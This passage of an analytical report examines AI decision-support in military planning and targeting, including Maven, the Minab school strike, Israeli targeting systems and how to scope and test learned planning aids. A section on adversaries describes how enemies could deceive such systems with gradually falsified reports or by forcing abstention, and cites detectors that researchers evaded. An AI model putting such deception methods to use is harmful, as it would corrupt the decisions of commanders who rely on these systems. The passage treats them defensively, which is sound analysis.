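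Fixed lists of options also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of prompts with "none of the above" added, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. Those 14 answers all proposed conditional cooperation, which a diplomat would often suggest but the original list did not include.

The human baseline is limited to 48 teams, mostly with an American outlook, playing one scenario against models that are now out of date. There is no human baseline for consistency, because none of these researchers asked the same expert the same question five times. Experts would surely vary too. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein report that two underwriters at the same insurance company typically differed by 55% when they priced the same case. Researchers could give officers the same crisis scenarios twice,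 a few months apart, and count how often their answers change. Until somebody does this, a figure such as 43% shows that a model is unstable, but not that it is less stable than the people it would advise.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) treats experiments of this kind as a way to test intuitions and generate hypotheses, but not as a replacement for history or experiments with people. That limit is sensible for studies of how states behave. A staff considering buying software can also use simulations to check whether a model's answers vary from run to run, even when no one knows the correct answer. Such variation is useful when the staff wants several different courses of action, but not when it asks which one to choose.

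The brigade at the river could test this by asking the model ten times which of its two plans to prefer, rewording the question and changing which plan comes first. The order matters because in the arms-control questions, which had only two options, Llama chose whichever came second 65% of the time. A model that was guessing would pick the same plan all ten times in only about one in 500 such tests, so ten identical answers would indicate a real preference, though not necessarily a sound one. In the escalation scenarios, Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

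## Decision-support systems in actual operations

Researchers can run a simulated crisis hundreds of times, but a headquarters plans a real operation once and mostly in secret. Outsiders learn about its software from official statements, press reports that often rely on anonymous sources, and their own inferences. Official statements can establish that a system exists and what its owner wants it to do, but they rarely include an error rate. In a 2024 review of American, Ukrainian and Israeli systems, Nadibaidze and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark found it hard to tell which technologies a product contains. They also say that people without privileged access can't easily determine what part a system played in a particular use of force.

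### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The first software marked vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. The project later grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. The system puts satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence on a shared map and helps officers turn a detected object into a proposed target. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that the version American forces used against Iran in 2026 also ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

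The most specific performance figures for Maven are from early 2024, when Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg that soldiers in an Army corps identified tanks correctly about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then, but a drop that large shows that average accuracy is a poor guide to performance in an unfamiliar setting.

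Bloomberg also interviewed Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. She confirmed that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. Her command had tried software that recommended an order of attack and which weapons to use, and she said it often did worse than people. Her remark is one of the few official statements about how well such software plans, because recommending an order of attack is closer to planning than finding a rocket launcher in a photograph is.

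Advocates of Maven usually point to the staff it saves. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that the same corps could match the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of 2,000. This comparison measures how many targets a cell can handle, not how many of them are correct. Communications and weapons also improved in the 20 years after the invasion, so Maven cannot account for the whole difference.

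### Agent Network and GenAI.mil

Two newer Pentagon programs come closer to staff planning. One of them, Agent Network, launched on June 25, 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the program, and that it should shorten the time it takes to turn intelligence into options for commanders. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the program's AI agents are meant to analyze operational data, recommend courses of action and take over coordination that staffs now do by hand. The Pentagon's website AI.mil includes campaign planning in the program's scope.

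These are statements of purpose, for which the Pentagon has not published results. Tucker (2026) adds in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that people remain worried about how powerful such agents are and who governs them. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision." His promise does not cover the earlier choice of a course of action, which largely determines which targets officers will consider.

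GenAI.mil has a more modest purpose and far more users. Soldiers, civilian employees and contractors use the website to access commercial language models for unclassified work. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and the Grok model on August 31, 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT Mil is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. The site is allowed to hold sensitive information but not classified information, and operation plans are usually classified, so "planning" here probably means preparing for exercises, budgets and supply more than choosing how to attack.

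*Google Gives AI Agents to the Pentagon*, a Persian-language article from the Iranian agency Mehr News citing Engadget, reports that 1.2 million people had used the Pentagon's AI site by March 2026, but only about 26,000 had completed AI training. Google had supplied eight ready-made agents, including one that summarizes meeting notes and another that checks whether a proposed action fits the national defense strategy. An officer can check a summary against the notes. A program can find a sentence in the strategy that an action contradicts, but deciding whether the action would serve the strategy takes judgment.

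Staff have also built more than 100,000 agents of their own, according to Williams in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*. The agents run about 25,000 sessions a day, or one per agent every four days on average, and many may have been tried once and abandoned. The numbers show that people want help with paperwork, but they don't measure how often the help was right.

### What AI did in the war with Iran

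The United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Most of what the public knows about AI's role in the war comes from two American officers and from newspapers. National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* reports testimony to Congress. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* retell a Bloomberg investigation from September.

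| Task | Who says AI did it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Process large volumes of information | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command (The New Indian Express) | What the software left out |
| Lower the classification of intelligence so that drone operators could see it | Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command (National Herald) | How often it released too much or too little |
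| Generate and rank targets | Press reports (Summers; The New Indian Express) | How many proposals officers rejected |
| Notice outdated or contradictory intelligence | Nobody, though some staff reportedly expected it to (Hindustan Times) | Whose job it was |
| Compare courses of action for the campaign | Nobody in any detail | Whether staffs used AI for this at all |

Lowering a document's classification is closer to ordinary staff work than the other items on the list are. A secret report often contains both a fact, such as the position of a missile launcher, and clues about how the Americans learned it. Staff have to remove the clues before they can share the fact more widely. No written rule fully covers this work, as with finding implied tasks in an order, but experienced officers can check a sample of the results.

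Conley told lawmakers that AI did this quickly. If it keeps too much secret, a drone operator will probably complain that he is missing information. If it reveals too much, the enemy may find the informant or change its radios, and the Americans may never learn why they lost the source. If the software revealed too much in one document out of 1,000, a command that released 10,000 documents would expose about ten sources, while its records would show only faster sharing. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon has since announced a wider trial of AI in handling classified material, and that a Pentagon memo called the existing procedures a danger to its mission.

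### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg's sources said the strike killed 123 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in all, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*), and members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the investigation report had been almost finished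 for months and would not be released until at least November 3 (cited in Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*). The report was still unpublished in late October, so everything known about its contents comes from anonymous officials, mostly through Bloomberg.

According to these officials, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. For almost a decade, satellite images had shown the changes, including walls, separate entrances and a playground. An intelligence analyst noticed some of them as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

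Several later checks might have caught the mistake. The administration's order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finish the target list. Citing Bloomberg, Mehr News reports in *Americans' Confession to the Massacre of Minab's Children* that Central Command had also cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that nobody on the team looked at the site before the strike. Mehr is an Iranian agency with an obvious interest in the case, but Hindustan Times also mentions cuts to civilian-protection staff.

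These cuts mattered because there were so many targets. If a careful check takes 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 250 hours. Ten people could finish in about three working days, while one person would need more than six weeks.

The officials' main claim about AI is that some people at Central Command relied on it too heavily, expecting Maven to warn them if intelligence was old or inconsistent. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike became public, the company built tools to look for such flaws. Maven may have worked as designed while its users assumed it would give warnings that Palantir had never agreed to provide.

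EconoTimes makes a stronger claim, which it attributes to Bloomberg, that Maven recommended the school as a target. The New Indian Express says that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack. Both could be true, since software can list a site that a database labels a "Revolutionary Guard facility", and an officer can then approve the list. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, but that was his opinion, not a finding of the investigation. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding concerns the attack as a whole and doesn't settle what the software did.

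Militaries have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. American databases still showed the embassy at its old address, and an intelligence officer's doubts about the target did not stop the attack. Planners without AI might therefore have bombed the school in Minab too. AI may still have made the mistake more likely by letting Central Command prepare more targets than its people could check, but the published accounts give no way to measure this.

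Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not guarantee control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In Minab, if the accounts are right, an officer who approved the target saw a database entry that looked normal. He could have caught the error only by checking evidence outside the system, such as a recent photograph.

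### Israel's systems in Gaza

Reporters and the Israeli army disagree about what the software used in Gaza does and how carefully officers check it. The army has acknowledged a system called Gospel, which recommends targets. The army's former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said in 2023 that it used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and produced 100 a day once it had activated its new "machine." Some of that increase may reflect more analysts and a wider definition of a target.

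In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported on another system, Lavender, in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it marked 37,000 people. The army checked a sample of several hundred, found that about 90% had been marked correctly, and then allowed officers to rely on the list. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

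If the 90% held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no such connection or only a loose one. But the sources also said that the length of the list depended on the army's cutoff score. People with lower scores resemble known militants less, so lowering the cutoff would probably increase the share of mistakes, and a sample taken at one cutoff doesn't give the error rate at another. The people who checked the sample may also have used the same intelligence as the software, in which case they would have missed errors in that intelligence.

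The army denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. However, an officer who led AI work in Israel's signals intelligence unit had said in a public lecture in 2023 that the unit used machine learning to find unknown Hamas members by their similarity to known ones. The lecture makes the broad denial hard to accept as it stands, but it doesn't confirm what Abraham's sources said about Lavender or the 20-second checks.

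Records of how long officers spent on each name and how many they rejected would settle much of the dispute. If one name in ten was wrong and officers rejected almost none, they were not really checking. The army has not released such records, and anonymous officers cannot supply them for the whole force.

In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) criticize data-driven targeting using Van Creveld's distinction between efficiency, which saves time and labor, and efficacy, which achieves the aim of the war. They compare precise strikes to a watch that is exact to a fraction of a second but set three hours wrong. In June 2025, they asked why so many targets had not made Hamas surrender. A ceasefire followed that October, after two years of war, but the number of targets doesn't show how much the software contributed to it.

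### Battlefield software in Ukraine

Ukraine's army uses a system called Delta to combine reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a common map. The army also uses GIS Arta, which passes a target to a suitable gun nearby, much as a taxi service assigns a car. Matching guns to targets is mostly a matter of calculation, because the software has the guns' positions and ranges.

In May 2022, Ukrainian artillery destroyed dozens of Russian vehicles as Russian forces tried to cross the Siverskyi Donets river. *The Times* of London reported that the gunners had used the GIS Arta software. A Ukrainian army engineer said on social media that he had scouted the river beforehand, picked out the most likely crossing site and worked out how long the Russians would need to build a bridge. If both accounts are right, the software helped to direct the fire, but an engineer predicted where the Russians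 would cross. Neither account shows how the battle would have gone if the gunners had used radios and paper maps instead.

Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, argues in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) that surveillance supported by AI has slowed the war in Ukraine, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review*. Even small units can be seen when they move, so an army first has to destroy the enemy's sensors. He sees the long battle for Bakhmut in 2022 and 2023 as an example. Mines, fortifications and a shortage of shells also slowed the armies, so AI's share is difficult to isolate.

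### King's findings and the case for smaller headquarters

King finds that AI mainly helps headquarters by processing data faster than people can. It can connect scattered reports, build a picture of the battlefield, and list likely targets and weapons that could hit them. People then have to decide what the picture means, weigh the political consequences of a strike, and persuade superiors and diplomats. He expects no significant role for AI in national strategy.

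He limits these judgments to roughly the next five years, which is wise because language models have improved a great deal since he did his research. His point about negotiation and responsibility will last longer because it doesn't depend on how good the software is.

An article in War on the Rocks on smaller headquarters bases its proposal for staffs on a similar division of work. It argues that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave largely intact the part that coordinates the information and is responsible for it. The change would start with the running estimate, the assessment that each staff section keeps up to date on its own subject. At the river, the supply section's estimate would cover fuel and spare rafts. Much of the work is collecting numbers and preparing slides, and the Army has found that commanders often leave briefings without the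 knowledge they need to make a decision.

Coordination also gets harder as headquarters add specialists in subjects such as cyber operations and space. With n staff sections, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs whose work may conflict, so going from six sections to 12 raises the number of pairs from 15 to 66. A smaller headquarters is also easier to hide and move, which helps it survive attacks by drones and long-range artillery.

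The article warns against cutting posts in proportion to the hours AI saves. Officers who can challenge a polished but wrong answer become more valuable when software writes most of the answers. Spare people also keep a headquarters working when it loses its network or a section chief. An enemy could exploit an overly thin staff by showing decoys to the headquarters' sensors, and the software would quickly process the false picture.

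Central Command used AI to handle more targets and reportedly cut the team that questioned them to one person, which is the kind of cut the article warns against. This supports the proposal's distinction between producing information and checking it, but it doesn't show that a headquarters can safely lose the people who produce it. Young officers learn to spot a bad supply estimate by writing estimates themselves, so the army would need another way to train the experts the proposal depends on.

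King, like Lindsay, expects automated systems to need many support staff, so headquarters may not shrink much overall. Some jobs may only move from the command post to a data center or a contractor. A smaller command post would still be harder to find, but total staff would fall by less than the cut at the command post.

Under the proposal, the Pentagon would choose one headquarters as a testbed. The trial should include days without a network and days with false data, since a small staff will probably look best when everything works. It should count the errors that reach the commander as well as the hours saved.

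### Why use in war is weak evidence of reliability

When a headquarters uses a system in war, that shows the software runs on real networks and somebody thinks it is worth the trouble, which a laboratory test can't show. But it is little evidence of how often the software is wrong, partly because of secrecy and partly because the public accounts are skewed. Armies publish successes more readily than failures, vendors want to sell their products, and officers who talk to reporters may be unusually unhappy with a system, so averaging their claims would not produce an error rate.

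Even someone with access to all the secret files couldn't compare the US war against Iran with the same war fought without Maven. The United States had powerful air forces and accurate missiles, and would probably have destroyed many of the same targets with older software, so the number of targets hit mostly measures the performance of the whole force. To isolate Maven's contribution, analysts would have to compare officers working with and without it on the same target files, including some outdated ones. Palantir's new checking tools would need the same kind of test, on errors other than the one in Minab.

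Many errors also go undetected. Suppose an air force makes 1,000 strikes and hits the chosen building in 950 of them, but 40 of those buildings were not what the database said. The air force reports 95% success, although only 91% of the strikes hit a correctly identified building. If its analysts use the same database to assess the damage, they will record the wrong buildings as destroyed enemy facilities. The error in Minab became known because a school was full of children, but a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse might never be discovered.

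Delay makes new systems look better than they are. Suppose half of all serious errors come to light within a year, at a steady rate. After three months, an army knows of

1 − 0.5^0.25 ≈ 16%

of them, so two known errors would suggest about 13 in total. The 2019 note about the school waited almost seven years before anybody connected it to the target list.

One well-documented disaster can show that a serious weakness exists. Investigators still have to find out whether it lies in the software, the data or the people, which is why the unpublished report on Minab matters so much.

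### From targeting to planning

Of the evidence from targeting, the findings about bad data apply best to planning, because planners rely on similar databases. A brigade's map may show an exit road that a farmer has since fenced off, or a bridge that can no longer bear a tank. If engineers recorded the change in another system, the software that schedules the crossing will use the old figure and still produce a neat timetable. Planners may also assume, as some staff at Central Command reportedly did with Maven, that the software has checked whether its information is current. A headquarters can address this with fairly little effort by naming the person who must check it and showing the date of each important fact.

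Evidence about hurried approval of targets applies less well to planning, because a staff usually has more time and more people to check a plan. But a plan is also harder to check than a target, which an officer can often check by looking at one more photograph. A course of action contains hundreds of linked assumptions about units, terrain and the enemy, and no single photograph will confirm them. The extra time helps only if the staff spends it checking the plan rather than asking the software for more plans.

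Error rates for recognizing objects hardly carry over to planning. A command can't judge from Maven's score for recognizing tanks whether a language model can find the implied tasks in an order or anticipate a counterattack. Planning also produces far fewer outputs than targeting, so a command gains experience with planning software much more slowly.

In British targeting practice, as Summers describes it, a legal adviser says whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser says whether it should. A lawful strike can still anger an ally or lead local people to stop helping the army. Planners face the same two kinds of question, such as whether a brigade could cross a river by noon and whether it should. Nearly all the software tasks that officials and reporters describe in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine help people work out what a force could do. No public source describes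 a trustworthy test of software used in a real operation to judge what a force should do.

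## How the scope of a learned system is set

After the strike on the Minab school, some staff at Central Command reportedly thought Maven should have warned them about old intelligence, while Palantir answered that finding such flaws was not its responsibility. A deployment scope settles questions like this in writing before anyone uses the system. It specifies who may use the software, for which tasks, with which inputs and under what conditions, and how much authority its output has.

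Early decision-support systems had less need for a written statement of scope. They relied heavily on intricate decision trees, as Wood and colleagues describe, and an officer could read a tree to see which situations it covered. A learned system accepts any input in the right format, and a language model accepts any text. Someone therefore has to write down the limits of its use, and testers have to check whether it works within them.

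### The parts of a scope statement

Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem and call the limit an operational design domain. SAE International, which sets vehicle standards, defines this as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including places, times of day, weather and types of road. For example, Nevada and California approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in 2023 for certain highways, in daylight and heavy traffic, at up to 40 miles an hour. The car has to recognize when these conditions are about to end and ask the driver to take over, so a limit it cannot detect, such as "no reckless drivers nearby", would be useless.

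In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes operational design domains for AI in general. She objects that most audits examine a model's general properties but not where people will use it. A general-purpose model without a defined domain has too many possible applications for anyone to assess all the risks.

The scope statement for a military planning aid needs some entries that a car's does not. It has to cover what the enemy may do, because the enemy may try to deceive the system. It also has to specify whether the output is a suggestion or an order. The table gives a scope statement for an invented learned system that helps a brigade plan its fuel supply.

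| Part | Entry for the fuel-planning aid |
|---|---|
| Task | Forecast each battalion's diesel use for the next 24 hours and propose deliveries. Do not decide which battalion goes short. |
| Inputs | Fuel reports less than 12 hours old, vehicle counts, engine hours, planned distances and the weather forecast |
| Place and period | Central Europe, April to October, with the tested version of the software |
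| Adversary | The enemy may attack convoys. Stop if he may have altered the fuel reports. |
| Users | Supply officers who have passed a test on the aid and its limits |
| Authority of the output | A proposal. A supply officer signs every delivery order, and no plan may leave a battalion with less than one day's fuel unless the commander agrees. |
| Conditions for withdrawal | The forecast for the brigade is wrong by more than 20% on two days out of seven, or the scope no longer fits the operation. The staff then returns to standard planning tables. |

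The first entry excludes rationing from the aid's scope because the right ration depends on what the commander wants to achieve. The other entries use numbers and dates wherever possible, because supply officers can check whether a report is less than 12 hours old but could disagree about whether conditions are "normal".

The rule about one day's fuel follows a distinction that Khlaaf takes from safety engineering. A system requirement describes what the system should achieve, such as choosing the correct lane for a turn. A safety requirement limits the harm the system may do in the process, for example by forbidding lane changes that force other drivers to brake hard. A system can meet its system requirements and still cause harm. For example, a fuel forecast that is accurate on average can leave a battalion stranded on one bad day. The minimum reserve protects the battalion whether or not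 the forecast met its specification.

The withdrawal rule needs some arithmetic too. Suppose that in familiar conditions the forecast is wrong by more than 20% on 5% of days. If the days are independent, the chance of two or more such days in a week is

1 − 0.95⁷ − 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ = 4.4%.

The staff would withdraw a system that was still sound about once every six months. If conditions change and the daily chance of a large error rises to 40%, the rule triggers within a week 84% of the time. A stricter rule would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

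This works because the staff learns each day how much fuel the brigade actually used the day before. The staff gets no such daily feedback on software that proposes courses of action, so the conditions for withdrawing it have to depend mostly on things the staff can see beforehand, such as a new theater, a new enemy or a new version of the model.

### What testing can support

Testers can support a scope statement by trying the system on cases drawn from it. Let p be the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen case. It will get through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

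p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 300 trials with no failures, its failure rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. A system that fails once in 100 cases would still get a perfect score in 300 trials about one time in 20, so a perfect score does not show that the system is perfect. A single failure in the 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back down to 1%.

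The limit applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose 290 of the 300 trials took place in summer and ten in winter. The limit is 1% for all the trials together, but 26% for the ten winter trials alone. A brigade that goes to war in January should use the 26% limit. Engines idle for longer in the cold and vehicles burn more fuel in snow, so the forecast could easily be worse in winter. The aid's scope ends in October because too few trials took place after that.

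Trials that resemble each other also provide less evidence. If the 300 days of data come from 30 exercises of ten days each, an odd feature of one exercise may spoil all ten of its forecasts. At the extreme, if the forecasts within each exercise always succeed or fail together, the testers have only 30 independent trials and the limit rises to 9.5%.

Khlaaf's more basic objection to failure rates is that techniques that assume random failures are unsuitable for AI. Hardware parts break at random, so engineers can measure how long a pump usually lasts, but software fails systematically. The same condition produces the same failure until someone changes the design.

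Random sampling answers part of this objection. Even if a certain condition always causes a failure, testers can estimate how often that condition occurs by drawing cases at random from the scope. But this doesn't identify the condition, and in use many cases that meet it may occur at once. If the aid fails whenever a battalion changes to a new type of truck, its failures will all occur in the week the trucks arrive. Testers therefore have to search for such conditions as well as count failures in a random sample.

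A limit of 1% may also be too loose or stricter than necessary, depending on the task. If six battalions each get a forecast every day for a month, a system that fails 1% of the time has an 84% chance of failing at least once. The brigade can tolerate that if it has a day's fuel in reserve. A 1% failure rate in identifying protected sites would be much more serious.

### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

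A written limit on a system's scope cannot stop a user from giving it another task. The surest way to enforce the limit is to restrict what the software can access. If the fuel aid can read reports but has no account that can send delivery orders, a model error cannot turn a proposal into an order.

Software can also check each input before it answers. The simplest check compares each value with its range in the training data. This catches a temperature of −30 °C if the training data contains nothing that cold, but it misses ordinary values in an unusual combination. For example, engine hours and distance usually rise together, but when a battalion queues for a day at a river crossing, its engines may run for hours while its vehicles hardly move.

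A better check measures how far the whole combination lies from past cases. Let z₁ and z₂ be the engine hours and the distance, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and let ρ be their correlation. The squared distance from the average case is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose ρ is 0.9. A day with engine hours and distance both 1.5 standard deviations above average gives d² = 2.4. A day with engine hours 1.5 standard deviations above average and distance 1.5 below gives d² = 45, although neither value is unusual on its own. If the past data follow a normal distribution, d² exceeds 9.2 on only 1% of ordinary days, so the software should flag the second day.

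Developers need a separate check like this because a learned system's own confidence can be misleading. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network can give answers with nearly 100% confidence for inputs extremely far from its training data.

Abstention means the system gives no answer and passes the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. Suppose the brigade has 1,000 forecasts to make. The aid gets 1% of the 600 routine ones wrong, 8% of the 250 with one unusual feature, and 36% of the 150 with several. The last column assumes that a manual estimate takes 20 minutes and is always right, and that each error takes the staff four hours to repair.

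| The aid answers | Coverage | Errors among its answers | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 8.0% | 320 hours |
| All but cases with several unusual features | 85% | 3.1% | 154 hours |
| Only routine cases | 60% | 1.0% | 157 hours |

Setting the aid to make the fewest errors would increase the total loss here, because the staff would spend too long on cases that the aid would usually get right. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule, which is to abstain when the chance of error exceeds the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from an error. In this example that threshold is 20/240, or 8.3%. If an error would leave tanks without fuel in front of the enemy, the loss from it is far greater and the aid should abstain more often.

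Chow's rule requires a good estimate of the chance of error for each case. The aid can learn to estimate this for fuel from thousands of past forecasts. There is no comparable record for courses of action, so a 90% confidence figure from a language model gives the staff little basis for applying the rule to its plan.

### An enemy who chooses the inputs

The calculation behind the 300 trials assumes that cases arise as randomly in use as they did in the test. Suppose the aid fails in one situation out of 200. It would have about a 22% chance of passing the whole test, and in ordinary use it would fail 0.5% of the time. But an enemy who discovers one of these situations can create it on any day he chooses, and the aid will fail every time he does. More random trials would not help much, because the enemy now controls how often the situation occurs.

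Checks for unfamiliar inputs are also weaker against an enemy, because they look for inputs that differ from past cases and a competent deceiver makes his false reports resemble those cases. If he has captured a radio, he might raise a battalion's reported fuel stocks by 2% a day. No single report would look strange, and developers who regularly retrain the check on recent data would teach it to accept the false ones. In 2017 the computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied ten published methods for detecting deliberately altered images and got around all ten.

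The enemy can also exploit abstention by making every case look unusual, for instance by jamming enough radios to delay all the fuel reports. If the aid abstains on all 1,000 forecasts instead of 150, the staff has 333 hours of manual work instead of 50, just when it is busiest. If the staff lowers the threshold so that the aid keeps forecasting, the aid makes the errors the enemy wanted.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, makes the same point in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. A developer can hope that nobody attacks the system in peacetime, but the user has to expect attacks in war. The ICRC warns that opponents can quickly make training data obsolete, and that an error in one function may spread to all the functions that follow.

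The entry on the adversary is therefore usually the least supported part of a scope statement. Testers can hire people to attack the system and record which methods work and how long they take to find. They can then say the system withstood certain attacks for two weeks, which is a much weaker claim than a failure rate of 1%. Staffs can also make deception harder by using information the enemy cannot easily alter, such as readings from the meters on the brigade's own fuel pumps, which show how much fuel it has issued. If the meters and reports disagree, a person should investigate before the aid makes another forecast.

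### The Pentagon's missing forecasts of accuracy

A commander needs to know how accurate a system will be in the coming operation, but a test only measures its accuracy under the test's conditions. In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kuntz argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict operational accuracy from test results. She traces errors to the training data, the algorithm, or the way a user interprets the result.

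According to Kuntz, some Pentagon programs have excellent measures, but she found no sign of measures that work across the department. That matters when commanders combine systems. Suppose two programs' systems each look for 100 enemy vehicles and raise 120 alerts, 90 of them correct. One program could report that its system finds 90% of vehicles, and the other that 75% of its system's alerts are correct. A headquarters that compared these figures would wrongly conclude that the first system is better.

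A simple forecasting tool would record errors separately for each condition and weight them by the mission. If the fuel aid's average error is 6% on roads and 14% across country, and 40% of the coming operation will be across country, the staff should expect an average error of

0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 14% = 9.2%.

This is better than quoting the average from an exercise held entirely on roads. It still assumes that the errors for each type of ground stay the same, and they may change if the enemy has mined the roads.

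Kuntz wants selected combatant commands and the Pentagon's reorganized AI office to develop competing tools, and the defense secretary to choose the best after a few years. The commands would also run war games over two to four years to test new ways of using AI and record the data needed for measurement. Competition makes sense when nobody knows which measures will work, but software may have changed completely by the time the secretary chooses.

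Her evidence comes from public sources, so the Pentagon may have classified tools she doesn't know about. She also focuses mainly on networks that find targets and fire on them. Planning aids are less dangerous, but their accuracy is often harder to predict, because testers can count misidentified tanks more easily than bad plans.

### Rules written by governments

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. The reliability principle requires its AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and requires the department to test safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout the system's life. Another principle requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These two principles cover part of a scope statement, namely the task and a way to withdraw the system. Kuntz calls such principles worthy but far too general. A program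 could satisfy the wording of the reliability principle with a use as vague as "support to planning".

NATO members put nearly the same wording about well-defined uses into their AI strategy in 2021 and reaffirmed their principles when they revised it in July 2024. The revised strategy also includes plans for testing AI across the alliance. Shared testing would save money, but one member's results are useful to another only within the same scope. A fuel-planning aid tested on German trucks in Bavaria may give wrong estimates for Norwegian trucks in the Arctic.

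The most detailed American rules apply to weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, deals more explicitly than most other documents with where a system will be used and against whom. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy who uses countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.

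The directive covers systems that can select and attack targets once somebody activates them, so it excludes most planning aids, including the fuel aid and a language model that drafts a course of action. That limit is reasonable for a rule about weapons, but planning software can still affect how a weapon is used. If the software proposes the area in which an autonomous munition may search, the directive applies to the munition but not to the software. An officer still has to approve the area and will need some basis for judging it other than the software's own map.

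Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy starts from the danger of moving too slowly. He wanted the armed forces to be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he accepted that this speed would bring some risk of imperfect AI. He also ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

The 30-day target is hard to combine with testing in defined uses. A test result applies only to the version tested, so each new model needs a new test. For the fuel aid, a computer can run 300 past days in minutes and compare the forecasts with the records. But if an experienced officer needs two hours to assess one course of action, assessing 300 takes 600 hours, which would occupy four full-time officers for almost the whole 30 days. Fast replacement therefore suits tasks whose answers software can check.

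Britain has broader rules for AI in defense. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers AI from office software to weapons, including planning aids. The main parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and riskier projects need higher-level approval. Naming a responsible person fixes a weakness of the American principles, but it doesn't give that person evidence, and an officer responsible for dozens of systems may end up approving documents more than examining them.

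### Advice for commanders

The ICRC's recommendations apply to software that informs decisions about the use of force. The ICRC holds that only humans can make legal determinations, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. More accurate software would not remove this limit. Software might estimate how many people are in a building, but the people who plan and order the attack are legally required to judge whether the harm would be excessive, and they remain responsible for that judgment.

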